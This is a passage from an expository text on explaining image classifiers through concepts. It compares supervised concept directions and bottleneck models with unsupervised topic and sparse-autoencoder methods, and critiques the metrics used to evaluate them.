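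Both approaches also depend on the images. A pooled fit preserves whatever fills the most patches, and a channel's label depends on what Broden contains. But an annotation-first method also depends on the list of concepts, so the analyst's expectations have more influence. Kim and colleagues suspected that two well-known networks were sensitive to gender and race. They tested those concepts and found, for example, that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The result matters, but this kind of test only finds biases that the analyst already suspects.

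A direction learned from labeled examples may not mean what its name suggests. Kim and colleagues learned a "CEO" direction from photos and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photos. A supervised direction captures whatever distinguishes the example images, so people should inspect its top images, as they would for a topic, rather than rely on the label.

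The strongest argument for unsupervised discovery is that it can find patterns nobody would have thought to annotate, such as the filters that linked fish to ambulances or the basketball jerseys that ranked above the ball. But an unexpected pattern may also be a mixture of concepts or an accident of one run, and a topic method alone can't distinguish these from a real pattern.

The two approaches can complement each other, because a small amount of annotation can test a pattern found without it. For example, Kim and colleagues followed up on a synthetic image that other researchers had generated, without annotations, to activate a "dumbbell" unit. The image unexpectedly included an arm holding the dumbbell. Kim and colleagues collected 30 photos for each of several concepts and found that "arms" mattered most to the dumbbell class.

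### Scoring topics against marked parts

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, tested Yeh and colleagues' method directly against annotated parts. They compared it with VEBI, which selects the filters relevant to each class, and ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples from each class. They used the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 architectures on photos of 70 bird classes and on a two-class face dataset.

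To get a map for each topic, they multiplied the topic's direction by the activations at every position of the last convolutional layer. They enlarged the map, kept the region above a threshold, and calculated its IoU with each marked part, such as a nose or a wing. The part with the highest IoU became the map's label.

Yeh and colleagues' method did poorly on the birds and was competitive only on the faces. VEBI did best overall, leading on four of the six combinations of network and dataset. The maps from all three methods with the highest overlap showed whole birds or parts of them, while those with the lowest overlap showed background foliage.

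The foliage shows why this test may be unfair to a topic method. If a network uses leaves to identify a woodland bird, a topic for leaves describes the network correctly but matches no part of the bird. A topic for the whole head also scores lower if the annotators marked the beak, eyes and crown separately. If the head covers 2,000 pixels and the beak 300 of them, a perfect map of the head has an IoU of only 0.15 with the beak. Yeh and colleagues looked for topics that preserve the network's accuracy, not for body parts. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also chose the number of topics, 20 for faces and 300 for birds, by classification accuracy.

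The scoring may also affect the comparison, because it depends on how many maps each method produces. A method's score for a part is the sum of the IoUs of its maps for that part, divided by the number of maps for that part from all the methods. Suppose two methods are compared on the beak. If one has 80 maps with an average IoU of 0.2, its score is 16/100, or 0.16. If the other has 20 maps with an average IoU of 0.4, its score is 8/100, or 0.08, which is half the first method's score despite twice the average IoU.

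They also tried ten thresholds, and the topic method's best result came at one end of the range in five of the six cases. A threshold beyond that end might have improved its score. Oramas is also a co-inventor of VEBI, which doesn't invalidate the result but makes an independent replication more desirable.

There is still a good reason to run the test, since papers often illustrate topics with highlighted regions that readers take to show specific things. Its results give an analyst who needs maps of bird parts a reason to choose another method. A better way to test whether topics explain the network would be to have people label each map freely, including the background, and then measure how the network's output changes when that topic is removed.

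### Comparing learned directions

Concepts can be compared in the activation space without maps. In a bottleneck model, each concept has a list of weights, which is multiplied by the activations to give the concept's score. Rocchi and colleagues compared these lists, which are supervised directions in the activation space, with the dictionaries of SAEs. They define a dictionary's concept cone as the set of vectors that can be formed by adding its entries with non-negative coefficients. They argue that if an SAE has found the patterns that people annotate, the supervised directions should lie in or near its cone.

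Their measure of this is coverage:

coverage = Σ ‖v̂‖² / Σ ‖v‖²

Here v is a supervised direction and v̂ is the best approximation to it from the dictionary, with a penalty that favours using few entries. For example, without the penalty, the best approximation to a bobcat's head, (1, 0, 4), using only grass and rabbit head is about (1.9, 1.3, 1.3). The squared lengths are 7.1 for the approximation and 17 for the original, so the coverage is 0.42.

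Two other measures use the activations of real images. R² is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the SAE's weights. F1 compares the 20 most active concepts in each image with the concepts that best match the 20 most active SAE entries, and is 1 if they agree completely. In each cell below, the first number is for a trained TopK SAE and the second for an untrained one with random weights.

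| Network and images | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
| Vision transformer, birds | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.07 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 |

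The random SAEs have much higher coverage in every row. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the random SAEs' lack of learned structure. Random entries point in all directions, so their sums can reach almost anywhere, just as sums of arrows pointing up, down, left and right can reach any point on a page. The researchers conclude that coverage means little by itself.

The trained SAEs may also have low coverage because a bottleneck's direction is for detecting a concept, while an SAE's dictionary entry is for rebuilding activations. The two can differ even when both concern the same pattern. For instance, the direction (−3, 2, 0) from the TCAV example separates grass from rabbit heads. A dictionary with the exact vectors for grass and rabbit head covers only 0.25 of it, because no sum of the two has a negative first channel. Yet for a patch with *a* parts grass and *b* parts rabbit head,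 the score along this direction is 4*a* − 9*b*. A linear formula can predict this score perfectly from the dictionary's weights, so R² would be 1. A dictionary can therefore find the right patterns and still have low coverage with high R², as in the table.

R² is the more convincing measure, especially on ImageNet, where training raises it from 0.20–0.32 to at least 0.71. On birds, the random SAEs already do nearly as well as the trained ones. The low F1 scores show that SAE entries do not match annotated concepts one to one. With an F1 of 0.17, only about three of an image's top 20 concepts agree. The SAEs contain much of the information in the annotated concepts, but it is spread over many entries.

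Rocchi and colleagues also compared six SAE designs on the birds. They favour the design with an L1 penalty and a related one, partly for their high coverage. With a ResNet-50, the L1 design's coverage was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for TopK. But a random dictionary reached 0.65 on the same network, so high coverage is a weak reason to prefer the L1 design. Replacing the supervised bottleneck with a random one lowered all the measures, which suggests that the human labels add something. Rocchi and colleagues treat those labels as a partial reference, since people annotate only some concepts and have their own biases.

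### Supervised and unsupervised bottlenecks

*CBM-Bench* evaluates both kinds of bottleneck model and tests whether supervised concepts depend on the right part of the image. It covers six supervised models and three datasets with marked parts: CUB (birds), PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. On CUB, five of the six models predicted 95% or 96% of the concepts correctly, and all six identified species about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50.

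The researchers made heatmaps to see where the evidence for a concept came from, and calculated the share of positive heat inside the marked region. The table gives the range of this share across the six models for each of two heatmap methods.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 26–40% | 53–68% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% |

Most of the heat falls outside the marked part in every case except the birds with Guided Grad-CAM. The exact figures depend on the type of heatmap and the size of the parts, so they should be interpreted cautiously. If a part covers 3% of an image, heat spread evenly over the image would score 3%. The scores for Pascal-Part, which has many small parts, may therefore be poor but not as bad as they look.

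Another test, which doesn't rely on heatmaps, uses synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute replaces another, so that the combination no longer fits the species. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly predicted that the old one was absent in 50% to 61%. One would expect these results if the models had memorised a list of attributes for each species.

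PartImageNet gives the clearest evidence that named concepts can carry information beyond what their names describe. It has only 40 part concepts for 158 classes, so many classes share the same parts. A classifier that receives the correct parts reaches about 12% accuracy. Three of the six bottleneck models pass on only yes-or-no concepts and reach 9% or 10%. The other three pass on continuous values and reach 71% to 75%, although all six predict the parts almost perfectly.

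The extra accuracy has to come from the exact values. For example, a model might output 0.91 for "wheel" on one kind of vehicle and 0.97 on another. Both values mean that a wheel is present, but the difference also identifies the class. An explanation that cites the wheel would then leave out what decided the answer. The yes-or-no models avoid this problem almost entirely, but they are nearly useless on this dataset because the list of annotated concepts is too short for the task.

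*CBM-Bench* also covers five unsupervised models, three of which take their concepts from SAEs. These models have no annotated concepts to check against, so it tests whether each topic is visually consistent. It takes the 15 images that activate a topic most, describes the regions responsible using DINOv2, and sorts them into two to six clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, the topic counts as a mixture. The two models with Matryoshka SAEs had the smallest share of mixtures on all three datasets.

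A second measure, which has a language model describe the regions in words, ranked the same two models among the worst. In a user study, both measures agreed to some extent with people's judgements, the visual one more closely. That closer agreement favours the Matryoshka SAEs, but the ranking depends on the choice of automatic judge. The test also covers only the top 15 images, so a topic that means one thing at its strongest and another at moderate levels would still pass.

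Removing a few important topics sharply reduced accuracy for most of the unsupervised models, so the new classifiers depend on those topics. The topics' active regions were only weakly similar across images, particularly on the datasets with small parts. The supervised concepts also scored only 34% to 52% on a similar measure.

These results can't show whether annotation or discovery gives better concepts, because the two groups of models were built on different networks and mostly evaluated with different tests. A direct comparison would use one network and one set of images. People would take the same intruder test on supervised concepts and discovered topics, without knowing which were which. Researchers would then remove each concept or topic from the activations and measure the effect on the network's output.
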